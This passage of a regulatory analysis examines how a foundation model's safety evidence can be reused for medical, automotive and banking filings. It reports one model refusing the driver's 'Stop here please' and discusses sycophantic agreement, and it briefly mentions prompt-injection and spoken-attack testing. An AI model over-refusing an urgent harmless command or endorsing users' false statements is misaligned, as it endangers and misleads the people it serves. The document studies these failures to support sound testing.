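UpDoc is designed so that the language model does not decide the dose, so the manufacturer needs less evidence about the model, but it still needs some. If the software recorded a spoken blood sugar of 140 as 240, the dose could be wrong even if the calculation was correct, and the public summaries give no error rate for spoken entries. The triage assistant can use this design only if fixed rules, rather than Model M, decide who needs emergency care.

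The other two precedents come from Aidoc, whose software flags urgent findings on CT scans so that radiologists see those scans sooner. The FDA (2026) cleared one version (K252970) in January for eleven findings, including appendicitis and bowel obstruction. It cleared a second (K253578) in February for four findings in the chest and shoulder. Both summaries describe a locked algorithm that Aidoc fine-tuned from a foundation model.

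For the February device, the FDA (2026) summary reports a test on 772 scans from six US sites, with three senior radiologists deciding the correct answers. The software detected between 94.8% and 97.8% of cases for each of four findings. The rate was lowest for collapsed lungs, where it missed 7 of 134 cases. The summary details these results but describes the foundation model only in general terms, without its architecture or training data. Aidoc may have told the FDA more in confidence.

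These clearances fit the principle of judging the finished device, but they are weak precedents for reusing another company's evidence. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) identifies the underlying model as Aidoc's own, so Aidoc was both developer and product maker. The model's job, analysing medical images, is also much narrower than Model M's.

According to Innolitics, only the two Aidoc summaries used the term "foundation model" as of 1 May 2026. The firm lists 14 cleared devices that may use such models or related methods, and it suspects that manufacturers choose older terms to make their products look more like existing devices. The list is generous, since it includes Paige Prostate, which Innolitics itself says runs on an older design. The UpDoc and Aidoc summaries do not provide a public example of a filing that relies on an outside developer's evidence.

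### A filing for the triage assistant

The manufacturer could use the 510(k) route if it finds a sufficiently similar device on the market. Otherwise it might use the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The table is for a manufacturer that follows the two standards and uses the FDA's discussion paper as a planning aid. "Reused" means the manufacturer uses the developer's material unchanged, "retested" means it repeats or extends a developer's test on the finished assistant, and "new" means it produces the entry itself.

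| Entry | What the manufacturer files | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Advice on urgency for adults who type in English, with a position on the risk grid | New |
| Identity of Model M | Version 1, its configuration and what it needs to run | Reused |
| Known faults of Model M | The developer's list, including dropped negations and unwarranted agreement | Reused |
| Architecture and training data | The developer's description, or a reference to its master file | Reused |
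| Requirements for Model M | Limits on the errors that matter in triage | New |
| Risk analysis | Hazards, estimates, controls and remaining risk | New |
| Negation test | The developer's sentences and patients' own wording | Retested |
| Everyday health questions | The developer's 600 health prompts, with independent graders | Retested |
| Unclear requests | The developer's 1,000 requests, counting harmful refusals as failures | Retested |
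| Emergency cases | About 4,750 cases, with no more than one miss | New |
| Unwarranted agreement | Conversations in which patients play down symptoms and ask repeatedly for reassurance | New |
| Attacks and misuse | Typed attempts to push the assistant outside its purpose | New |
| Clinical confirmation | Shadow deployment beside a nurse advice line, then a study with patients | New |
| Usability and cybersecurity | Tests of the app with its intended users and of its connections | New |
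| Monitoring after sale | Regular clinician review of real conversations, and a plan for handling changes | New |

The manufacturer leaves out the payslip attack and the medical-exam score, which would make the filing longer without supporting any of its claims.

For the three retested entries, the developer would have to share its private negation sentences in confidence or run them on the assistant for the manufacturer. This is worthwhile because the old result gives the manufacturer a baseline. If the assistant drops the negation in 0.7% of the developer's sentences and 3% of patients' messages, the patients' wording is probably the cause. If it drops 3% in both, the manufacturer should first check its own instructions and filters.

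## Using the evidence for a vehicle

The carmaker has to repeat almost every test it wants to cite, because Model M's developer tested the model with typed sentences and recorded no response times. The carmaker also needs evidence the developer had no reason to collect, and four engineering standards describe most of that evidence.

### Four standards

Under ISO 26262, engineers work out what could happen if the car's electronics or software malfunction. They rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, or no level if ordinary quality control is enough. Suppose the in-car assistant starts to overtake after the driver has told it not to. This hazard gets level C because the crash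 could be fatal, cars are often on roads where overtaking is possible, and most but not all drivers would brake or steer back in time.

Training a language model is very different from the development process that ISO 26262 prescribes for level C. But the standard allows the carmaker to assign the entire level C requirement to another component if that component is sufficiently independent of Model M. If separate driving software meets level C and checks every command against the sensors, Model M needs only ordinary quality control for this hazard. The driving software still can't correct some errors, such as a safe turn into the wrong street or a command that Model M never sends.

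ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. McDermid and colleagues suggest that the car industry may have overlooked this problem because safety engineers used to assume that a system working as intended was safe. The standard covers the dropped "not" because the model misreads the sentence even though the chips work and the code runs as written. Engineers look for conditions that trigger these errors, such as a passenger talking over the driver. They then try to reduce the number of dangerous situations, including those nobody has thought of yet. The standard also covers correct commands that arrive too late.

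ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles. It includes a few short sections on value alignment, which it defines as behaviour that matches human values and what people expect the system to do. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* lists five methods that the standard suggests: adversarial testing, robustness testing, ethical frameworks, value specification and reward modelling. Value specification can mean writing the desired behaviour into the model's instructions. The carmaker can do this, but some researchers have criticised relying on the model to police itself, since the instructions work only if the model follows them. Reward modelling uses people's preferences to train the model. The developer normally has to do this because it takes so many resources, so the carmaker needs the developer's record of which behaviour was rewarded.

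UL 4600 is a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists topics that a company's safety case must address, but does not prescribe particular tests or pass marks. A driver is in charge of a car with the in-car assistant, so the assistant falls outside the standard's main scope. The carmaker can still use the list to look for gaps in its safety argument.

### The Talk2Drive experiment

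*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* reports a test of both delay and value alignment. Researchers from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover used Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. Whisper, a speech-recognition program, transcribes what the driver says. A language model reads the transcript, along with instructions for the current situation, and chooses a command for the car.

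The researchers tested four models in a sandbox by speaking the same 30 commands live to each one, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. They compared each model's choices with those of Talk2Drive's keyword rule, which picks a command based on particular words in the request.

| Model | Agreement with the keyword rule | Mean delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21 of 30 (70.0%) | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
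| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 17.5 seconds for the model alone | 105.1 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 of 30 (56.7%) | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds |

A car at 100 km/h travels about 50 metres in 1.8 seconds and nearly three kilometres in 105 seconds. The researchers abandoned a fifth model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because it was too slow. They conclude that models which reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. They base this broad conclusion on one completed run and one abandoned run, and a newer model or a setting with less reasoning might be much faster. But even the fastest mean delay in the table is too long for an urgent command.

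The agreement figures do not measure how often the models were right, because the keyword rule can itself be wrong. When the driver said "Please speed up", the rule chose a lane change to the left. All four models did the same, so each was counted as agreeing, although the driver had not asked to change lanes. When the driver said that the vehicle in front was weird, the rule chose a lane change to the right. GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed instead, which counted as a disagreement even though it may well have been safer.

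Some errors began in Whisper's transcription, before the model received any text. Whisper's average word error rate ranged from about 9% to 17% between runs. In the Claude run, "Slow down and move to the right lane" produced an empty transcript, and the model chose a lane change to the left. A carmaker could prevent that error by rejecting empty transcripts. But in the GPT-5.2 run, Whisper turned a request to leave a car park into Welsh, and the model still chose the exit.

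The most worrying result came when the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist. The other three models chose to stop. The researchers treat the refusal as a failure of value alignment, because training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless or urgent ones.

This one refusal shows that a system built this way can fail to pass on an order to stop. The researchers say they wanted to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they happen. With only 30 commands, agreement of 56.7% is compatible with a true rate from about 37% to 75%, and agreement of 70% with one from about 51% to 85%. These ranges overlap so much that the ranking means little. The researchers also spoke the commands again for each model, so some models received worse transcripts than others.

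Thirty trials without a failure wouldn't establish much either. A model that obeyed all 30 commands could still refuse up to 9.5% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The longest delay in 30 trials is also a poor estimate of the longest delay in a million.

### Model M as a safety element out of context

The ISO 26262 procedure for a safety element out of context, a part that a supplier develops before it knows which car will use it, has six steps:

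1. The supplier describes the part and assumes how a car will use it.
2. It derives safety requirements for the part from that assumed use, with an integrity level for each.
3. It designs and tests the part to meet those requirements.
4. It gives the carmaker the assumptions along with the evidence.
5. The carmaker analyses its actual vehicle and checks each assumption against it.
6. If an assumption is wrong, the carmaker changes the vehicle, the supplier changes the part, or they show that the difference is harmless.

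The assumptions serve the same purpose as the conditions of use in a modular safety case. Suppose Model M's developer assumes that the model will read one transcribed request at a time and return one command from a fixed list. The table shows what the developer might write and what the carmaker might find.

| Developer's assumption or requirement | What the carmaker finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
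| The car accepts only commands on the list | The driving software rejects everything else | Met |
| The transcript has at most 5 wrong words in 100 | It has 12 in 100 with the windows open | Not met; improve the microphones or retest with real transcripts |
| Model M drops a "not" in at most 1% of requests | The carmaker can tolerate only 0.1% for overtaking and turning | Too weak; have the driver confirm these manoeuvres |
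| Model M answers within two seconds over a good connection | The car loses its connection in tunnels | Not met; discard late commands and tell the driver |
| The car checks each manoeuvre against its sensors | The driving software does this | Met |
| The driver can stop the car without Model M | The brake pedal works independently | Met, if the driver is able to brake |

Every remedy in the table changes the car or the tests rather than the model. A brake supplier might redesign a part for a large customer, but a developer is unlikely to retrain a general-purpose model for one carmaker.

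The last row needs more thought, because a driver who feels faint may be unable to press the pedal. The carmaker could add a simple rule that responds to the word "stop" without waiting for Model M. But the rule would also respond to "don't stop here" and might halt the car in a live lane. A large button that a passenger could also reach would avoid this problem because it doesn't rely on speech.

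Strictly speaking, Model M isn't a safety element out of context. The supplier of such an element is supposed to write the requirements first and build the part to meet them, but Model M's developer finished training before it wrote anything about driving. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* points out that carmakers could previously require a machine-learning supplier to follow good practice from data collection to testing, but have little such control over a general-purpose model. The carmaker can still use the method of writing down assumptions and checking them, but it shouldn't tell an approval authority that the developer built Model M to ISO 26262.

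The variety of possible uses is another difficulty, as it was with the electric motor that McDermid and colleagues describe. Model M could choose a radio station, explain why the car braked, plan a route or request a lane change, and each use needs different safety requirements. The developer can keep the work manageable by limiting its assumptions to one use, as in the table. But this saves effort only if several carmakers want that use, and the developer has to start again for the next one.

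### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which each country can choose to make part of its own law.

The UN Regulation is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month. However, the United Nations (2026) formally notified governments on 30 July that they had six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027.

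The rules contain few numerical pass marks. In a meeting report reproduced in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, from the vehicle regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the main duties as they stood in the January draft.

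The manufacturer must run a safety management system, an organised way of handling safety from development until after sale. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. If the manufacturer used Model M in an automated driving system, it would need procedures for choosing the model, reviewing the developer's fault reports and deciding who can halt a release.

The manufacturer must also write a safety case showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It must define the conditions in which the system may operate, including road types, speeds, weather and light. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

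Evidence can come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, but the manufacturer has to show that each test environment is credible. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or more tests. An amendment proposed in June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For example, if the carmaker simulated road noise by adding a recording to clear speech, it should say that the simulation doesn't capture how people's speech changes when they have to shout.

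According to GlobalAutoRegs' (2026) summary of the draft guidance on the rules, the people who test a system should represent its expected users and should not all be engineers. Manufacturers should explain how they chose the number of participants, ideally with calculations. The guidance mentions the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 but does not require outside laboratories to be accredited under it. Lack of accreditation alone would therefore not rule out a developer's own tests, though the carmaker would still have to show that the results were sound.

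After sale, the manufacturer must monitor the driving system, investigate incidents and report the important ones to the authorities. The car must also store data about the system's performance. If a car turned the wrong way, investigators would need the audio or transcript as well as the command to tell whether Whisper or Model M had made the mistake. But the rules may not require a recording of the conversation, and drivers might object to one. The suppliers' association CLEPA warns in *Shaping the standard* (2026) that excessive data storage could raise costs and complicate vehicle design.

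### What suppliers have to provide

Sidley and Inside Global Tech describe these duties as the manufacturer's, and neither mentions a separate filing for suppliers. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety case, so a supplier's evidence matters when that case depends on it. Model M's developer would therefore have to give the carmaker whatever it needs to defend its claims about the model, and the two companies would settle the details by contract. Carmakers will pass many of the authority's questions on to their suppliers. CLEPA expects the rules to affect how companies throughout the supply chain develop and validate technology and demonstrate its safety.

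The carmaker should ask for the model version, configuration, known faults, test methods and underlying results, and for permission to show them to the authority. It should also ask for prompt notice of new faults, because it has to monitor cars already on the road. A marketing summary saying that Model M passed its safety tests would not let the carmaker answer basic questions.

Britain has suggested a more formal way to reuse suppliers' evidence. In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK and its vehicle approval agency discuss approving an automated driving system as a separate technical unit. An authority could then assess the system once instead of repeating the whole assessment for every type of vehicle that uses it. The paper identifies problems, including requirements that are hard to split between companies, suppliers withholding information and uncertainty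 over who is legally responsible. It suggests that the companies share safety management duties and still test the system in actual vehicles.

This proposal resembles the FDA's idea of a master file, but a master file would describe a foundation model without approving it, while the UK proposal would approve a driving system. Model M would be only one component of such a system, so the approval would not cover Model M in another company's product.

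Authorities are also considering AI models that perform the whole driving task, from reading the sensors to choosing a manoeuvre. Japan proposed in October that the UN group identify the problems specific to these systems before amending the rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists Japan's concerns as limited visibility into decisions, results that are hard to reproduce and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. All three would apply if the carmaker let Model M drive, which is a good reason to limit it to choosing commands.

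### In-car assistants outside the UN rules

The new rules apply to systems that can do all the driving in the conditions they are designed for, even if a person must sometimes take over. They do not cover an assistant that only chooses music or explains a warning light, or one that helps to steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The hypothetical in-car assistant is of this last kind, so it would come under the new rules only as part of a car that drives itself.

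For cars with a responsible driver, the closest UN rule is Regulation No. 171, which has been in force since September 2024. It covers systems that provide sustained help with both steering and speed. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires the system to check that the driver is paying attention and to let the driver intervene at any time. A carmaker that keeps a driver in charge still needs evidence, because authorities audit the manufacturer's documents and use track tests, road tests and monitoring after sale.

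Under the regulation, if the system initiates a manoeuvre, it must be designed to aim to follow national traffic rules. If the driver initiates it, the system only assists and does not ensure that the manoeuvre is legal. An overtaking manoeuvre that begins because Model M left "not" out of the driver's instruction fits neither description well, because the system carries it out as the driver's command although the driver asked for the opposite. The carmaker would be wise to treat every command from Model M as initiated by the system and check it against the traffic rules.

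Some requirements in the regulation are difficult to test directly, so authorities examine the design instead, including its control strategies. This works for the driving software, whose rules an engineer can read, but not for Model M, because nobody can yet read a language model's internals well enough to confirm how it will handle every request. The carmaker can make the audit easier by putting the safety rules in the driving software.

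The regulation also warns that drivers may supervise a system less as it gets better. After a long run of correct responses, a driver may be looking away when the assistant makes a mistake, so the carmaker cannot assume that the driver will catch the few requests Model M misreads.

### Self-certification in the United States

Sidley explains that US federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, so the UN rules' broad test of "unreasonable risk" is hard to adopt as a standard. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

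According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to begin a process for incorporating some or all of an adopted regulation. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that possible topics include safety cases and safety management, and that the agency will take comments until 31 July 2027.

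A US carmaker certifies its own vehicles, so it could have a complete evidence file for the in-car assistant that no official reads before the car goes on sale. No federal standard sets a maximum rate of misunderstood voice commands, so the carmaker has nothing to certify on that point. It would still need the evidence after a crash, when NHTSA might investigate a defect or an injured driver might sue. NHTSA has sought to renew its incident-reporting requirements for automated driving and for driver assistance that controls both steering and speed.

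Under type approval, an outside authority can find a weak safety argument before anyone is hurt, but the process delays sales and depends on the authority's expertise. Self-certification lets a carmaker introduce an assistant sooner and leaves more of the checking to its own engineers. A carmaker that sells in both kinds of market has good reason to prepare one file that meets the stricter requirements and use it in both.

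### A filing for the in-car assistant

The table assumes that a driver remains in charge and that separate driving software checks every manoeuvre. The labels in the last column mean the same as in the medical filing.

| Entry | What the carmaker files | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Function and driver's role | The list of commands, where the assistant works and what the driver must supervise | New |
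| Identity of Model M | Version 1 and its configuration | Reused |
| Known faults of Model M | The developer's list, including dropped negations and unwarranted agreement | Reused |
| Training and rewards | The developer's description, for the discussion of value alignment | Reused |
| Developer's assumptions | The written assumptions for choosing one command from a list | Reused |
| Check of those assumptions | Measurements from the actual car, with a remedy for each mismatch | New |
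| Hazard analysis | Integrity levels for faults, and conditions that could trigger harm without one | New |
| Negation test | The developer's 5,000 sentences, spoken over road noise, plus drivers' own wording | Retested |
| Unwarranted agreement | The developer's 3,000 conversations, spoken in the car | Retested |
| Unclear requests | The developer's 1,000 requests, counting harmful refusals as failures | Retested |
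| Driving commands | Permitted and forbidden commands, including many ways of asking the car to stop | New |
| Delay | Times from the end of speech to the car's response, including with poor reception | New |
| Spoken attacks | Instructions from passengers, the radio and people outside the car | New |
| Driving software | Evidence that it blocks at least 99 of every 100 dangerous commands | New |
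| Driver supervision | Tests of attention, braking and override with ordinary drivers | New |
| Track and road tests | Performance of the complete car | New |
| Monitoring after sale | Incident reports, stored commands and a procedure for software updates | New |

The carmaker leaves out the payslip attack, the medical-exam score and the 3,000 everyday prompts, which included no driving commands.

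It should run the negation sentences twice, once as correctly typed text and once spoken into the car's microphone. If Model M drops the "not" in 0.7% of the typed sentences and 4% of the spoken ones, speech recognition probably causes most of the extra errors. Replacing Model M would then help little, but a better microphone might solve most of the problem.

Delay is easier to test than understanding because a computer can time the responses without a human reviewer. About 3,000 commands with no late response would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a thousand responses is late. The carmaker would have to spread the commands over different roads, networks and times of day, because testing only in a car park with excellent reception would reveal almost nothing about delays in tunnels.

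## Using the evidence in a bank

A bank's own staff test the credit assistant, write a validation report and keep it. The bank does not file the assistant with anyone, but an examiner may ask to see the report months later, or may never ask. The bank can reuse more of Model M's results than the device manufacturer or the carmaker can, because loan officers type in English and work from documents, much as the developer's testers did. The standard those results have to meet is less clear, at least in the United States, where regulators left generative AI out of their main guidance on models in April 2026.

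### Model risk management

Banks relied on models long before language models existed. A typical example is a scorecard, which turns an applicant's income, debts and repayment record into a probability of default. Banks use model risk management to catch models that are wrong or used for the wrong purpose. US regulators describe this process in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

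The bank starts with an inventory of every model it uses or is developing, with enough information to understand the risks. Model M gets one row in this inventory, beside the scorecard. The developer's inventory for Model M is a different document that lists test results.

Validators then check that the model is conceptually sound, meaning that its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. They would worry about a scorecard built only on loans from a boom, when few borrowers lost their jobs. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's outputs with what happened. If the scorecard predicted 300 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 420 defaulted, it probably needs recalibrating. Monitoring repeats such comparisons after launch, because customers and the economy change.

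The last part is what the agencies call "effective challenge". They want the model reviewed by objective experts who know enough to criticise it, are independent enough to do so honestly, and have the standing to get it changed. An analyst who finds a serious fault but cannot delay the launch lacks that standing.

Conceptual soundness is the hardest part to apply to Model M. Nobody has a theory that explains why a language model reads a payslip correctly, and the developer keeps much of the design secret. The agencies accept that theory has limited use for some models, and suggest comparing them with other models or using interpretability measures, which help explain how a model reaches its output. This advice suits Model M well enough, although the agencies were not writing about generative AI.

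### Validating a model from the outside

In their section on vendor products, the agencies acknowledge that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods. They still expect the bank's staff or an outside firm to validate the product. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, keep checking that the model is fit for purpose, and justify any customisation. Model M's evidence file helps with the first of these tasks, but the bank has to do the rest.

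The bank's best test material is its own closed loan files, which cannot be in Model M's training data unless the bank shared them. Suppose validators run the credit assistant on 2,000 closed files, compare each draft with the documents and find a false statement in 30 drafts, or 1.5%. At 20,000 drafts a year, about 300 would contain a false statement. The files also contain loan officers' write-ups, so the validators can grade those too and see whether the assistant does worse than the officers.

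The bank also needs to know what share of errors its officers would catch. It could plant 100 false statements in drafts over several weeks, and remove any the officers miss before a decision goes out. If the officers corrected 70, about 90 of the 300 faulty drafts a year would influence a decision. The developer cannot supply that share, because it depends on how carefully this bank's officers read the drafts.

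The bank can also rerun 300 of the developer's negation sentences on its own configuration. At the published rate, it should expect about two failures. Four would be unremarkable, but twenty would suggest that the bank's standing instructions had made the model worse at handling negation. With only 300 sentences, the test can detect only a large change in the failure rate.

Loan repayments are a poor test of the assistant because they are missing for everyone the bank refused. If a draft wrongly states that an applicant missed payments and the officer refuses the loan, the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The bank could learn something by approving a small random sample of borderline refusals, but this would lead to some extra defaults. Comparing drafts with the documents is cheaper and works for both approvals and refusals.

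Validators can also give the same files to a second model and read the cases where the two disagree. This saves reading time but misses any error the models share.

### Why banks write validation reports

A safety case is an argument that a product is acceptably unlikely to cause a particular harm. A bank's validator instead starts with the model and checks whether it performs as expected. The resulting report lists the tests, the model's limitations, any restrictions on its use and the faults that someone has to fix.

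This suits the models that banks have long used. A credit scorecard will be wrong about some borrowers, so a bank covers the expected losses through the interest it charges and holds capital against larger losses. Supervision is also continuous, so there is no approval date by which the bank would need a safety argument.

The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and they judge a model's importance partly by how much business depends on it. A wrongful loan refusal can look minor under this definition because the bank loses only the profit on one loan, even though the applicant may lose a house. A validation report could therefore cover the bank's losses thoroughly and barely mention the applicant's, which consumer law addresses separately.

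Most of a safety case still has a natural place in a validation report.

| Part of Model M's safety case | Place in the bank's report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Purpose and performance limit | Model M endorses a user's false statement at most 2% of the time |
| Conditions of use | Limitations and restrictions | Officers type in English and state each point only once |
| Evidence | Developmental testing | 42 failures in 3,000 conversations |
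| Argument | Conceptual soundness | Why the invented conversations resemble officers' remarks |
| Claim still without support | Open finding, with an owner and a deadline | Nobody has tested the bank's filter for hidden instructions |

The argument is the easiest of these to leave out, because a validator short of time can summarise the developer's documents under "conceptual soundness" without explaining why they apply to loan officers.

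### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, that large banks had built whole departments around. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models, a handbook booklet for examiners, and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

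Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, finds the new guidance shorter and less prescriptive. The agencies now consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. They also put less weight on separating validators from the people who build models. The 2011 text covered reporting lines and pay, while under the new one the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. That is reasonable for a small bank with two qualified people, but riskier for the credit assistant if its reviewers answer to a manager who has promised a launch date.

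The credit assistant falls outside the guidance for two reasons. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a drafted decision with reasons hardly fits that definition. In a footnote, they also exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) as "novel and rapidly evolving". Oddly, if a scorecard estimates a 12% chance of default and Model M reads that estimate and drafts a refusal, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model.

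Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technology may need a different approach. Bowman expects banks' other risk-management and governance practices to cover generative AI in the meantime.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and the agencies state that failing to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism. They can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor control of model risk. An examiner could not criticise a bank merely for skipping the outcomes analysis of its scorecard, but the agencies could act if the bank broke lending law as a result.

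Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing the risks from AI, wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue criticism. American Banker's opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies excluded generative AI because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, not necessarily because it needs no governance. The footnote supports this reading because it tells banks to use their own risk-management practices to choose controls for the excluded tools.

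### What a US bank can measure the evidence against

The agencies promised in April to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The Daily Record (2026) described it in June as still planned, and it does not appear to have been published by early December. Such a request would only collect views before the agencies decide whether to act, and would impose no new rules.

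The bank therefore has to choose its own standard. The obvious choice is to apply SR 26-2 voluntarily, because the bank's validators already know the method and the questions in the section on vendor products are sensible ones to ask about Model M. Several other documents can supply parts of the standard.

The 2023 guidance on third-party risk covers the bank's contract with the developer. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies proposed a replacement on 11 September, under which banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in regulated banking activities. Like the current guidance, the replacement would be non-binding, and the agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management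 Guidance* (2026). The bank could use either version to decide what to demand from the developer, such as notice of new faults, but neither would relieve the bank of responsibility for a bad draft.

The Treasury Department published an AI risk management framework and a lexicon for financial services in February 2026. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) describes them as the first two of six planned resources. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have offered more practical detail. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. A small state-chartered bank may therefore have a better idea of what its examiner will ask than a large national bank does.

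Internationally, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, consulted in June on 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI. Orrick (2026) summarises the practice on suppliers as covering performance, transparency, data quality, business continuity and dependence on a few companies. Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, reported the release of the guidance in October. The FSB's work is not binding, but Skadden (2026), in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, expects it to influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own governance with it.

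These documents can help a bank organise its evidence, but they do not set a limit on how many of its 20,000 drafts may contain a false statement. Regulators didn't set a single error rate for scorecards either, but banks have decades of experience with scorecards, whereas the OCC describes industry approaches to validating advanced AI as still evolving. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes that description from a report in which the OCC also suggests that banks may expand generative AI into "material financial decisions".

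### What supervisors asked in 2026

Supervisors left generative AI out of the guidance but have kept asking about it. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that they had begun raising AI during routine examinations. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that the enquiries were written and verbal, and that regulators were trying to understand how banks use the technology rather than prescribing anything.

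By October the questions were more specific. Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators were asking banks about advanced AI, specifically whether they use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. These reports rely on unnamed sources and concern cyberattacks and financial stability more than lending, so a bank could answer every reported question well without having tested a single draft.

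Bowman's own questions fit the credit assistant more closely. Bowman wants supervisors to ask whether a bank uses AI for material tasks, how many employees have access to it, and whether it directly affects customers, "as with credit determinations". In July, InvestmentNews' *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (2026) reported Bowman's argument that low-risk uses deserve lighter supervision. Even a small bank would struggle to present a tool that drafts loan refusals as low-risk.

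### Britain, Canada and Singapore

The consultancy CRA (2026) says international approaches to model and AI risk are increasingly divergent. Britain, Canada and Singapore all define models more broadly or address AI directly.

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, published in May 2023 and effective a year later, applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it can cover a system that drafts text. The regulator also expects a bank to make sure that suppliers' models have been validated to the bank's own standard, and to check their performance against the bank's own outcomes. A US bank with a subsidiary in London might have to include the credit assistant in its model inventory in the UK but not in the US.

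Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model, covers models from outside suppliers and applies to insurers as well as banks. It takes effect on 1 May 2027.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The draft covers generative AI and AI agents at all financial institutions. It would have them keep an inventory of AI uses and rate each by impact, complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Institutions would get 12 months to adapt after the final version is published.

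These texts are expectations that supervisors apply with judgement, and like SR 26-2, they set no maximum error rate. But they do settle whether someone should validate the credit assistant. The EU covers lending through its AI Act, which classes the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

### Oversight of critical suppliers

The EU and the UK can also supervise some technology suppliers directly, which reduces the need for each bank to question them alone. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, the European financial authorities designate suppliers that the financial sector depends on, and can then demand information from them, inspect them and make recommendations. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also develop AI models, but they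 were listed as providers of computing services. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list.

In the UK, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", and the rules for them took effect on 1 January 2025. A year later it had designated none, and in January 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised the delay and urged the Treasury to include AI and cloud suppliers. The EU authorities revise their list annually, so a bank should check the current designations in both places before relying on them.

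Designating Model M's developer would help the bank less than it might hope, because both regimes are about keeping services running through cyberattacks and outages. Continuity matters more when many banks rely on one model, but an inspector could find the developer's backup systems excellent without having any reason to check how often Model M misreads a loan file.

### Evidence only the bank can produce

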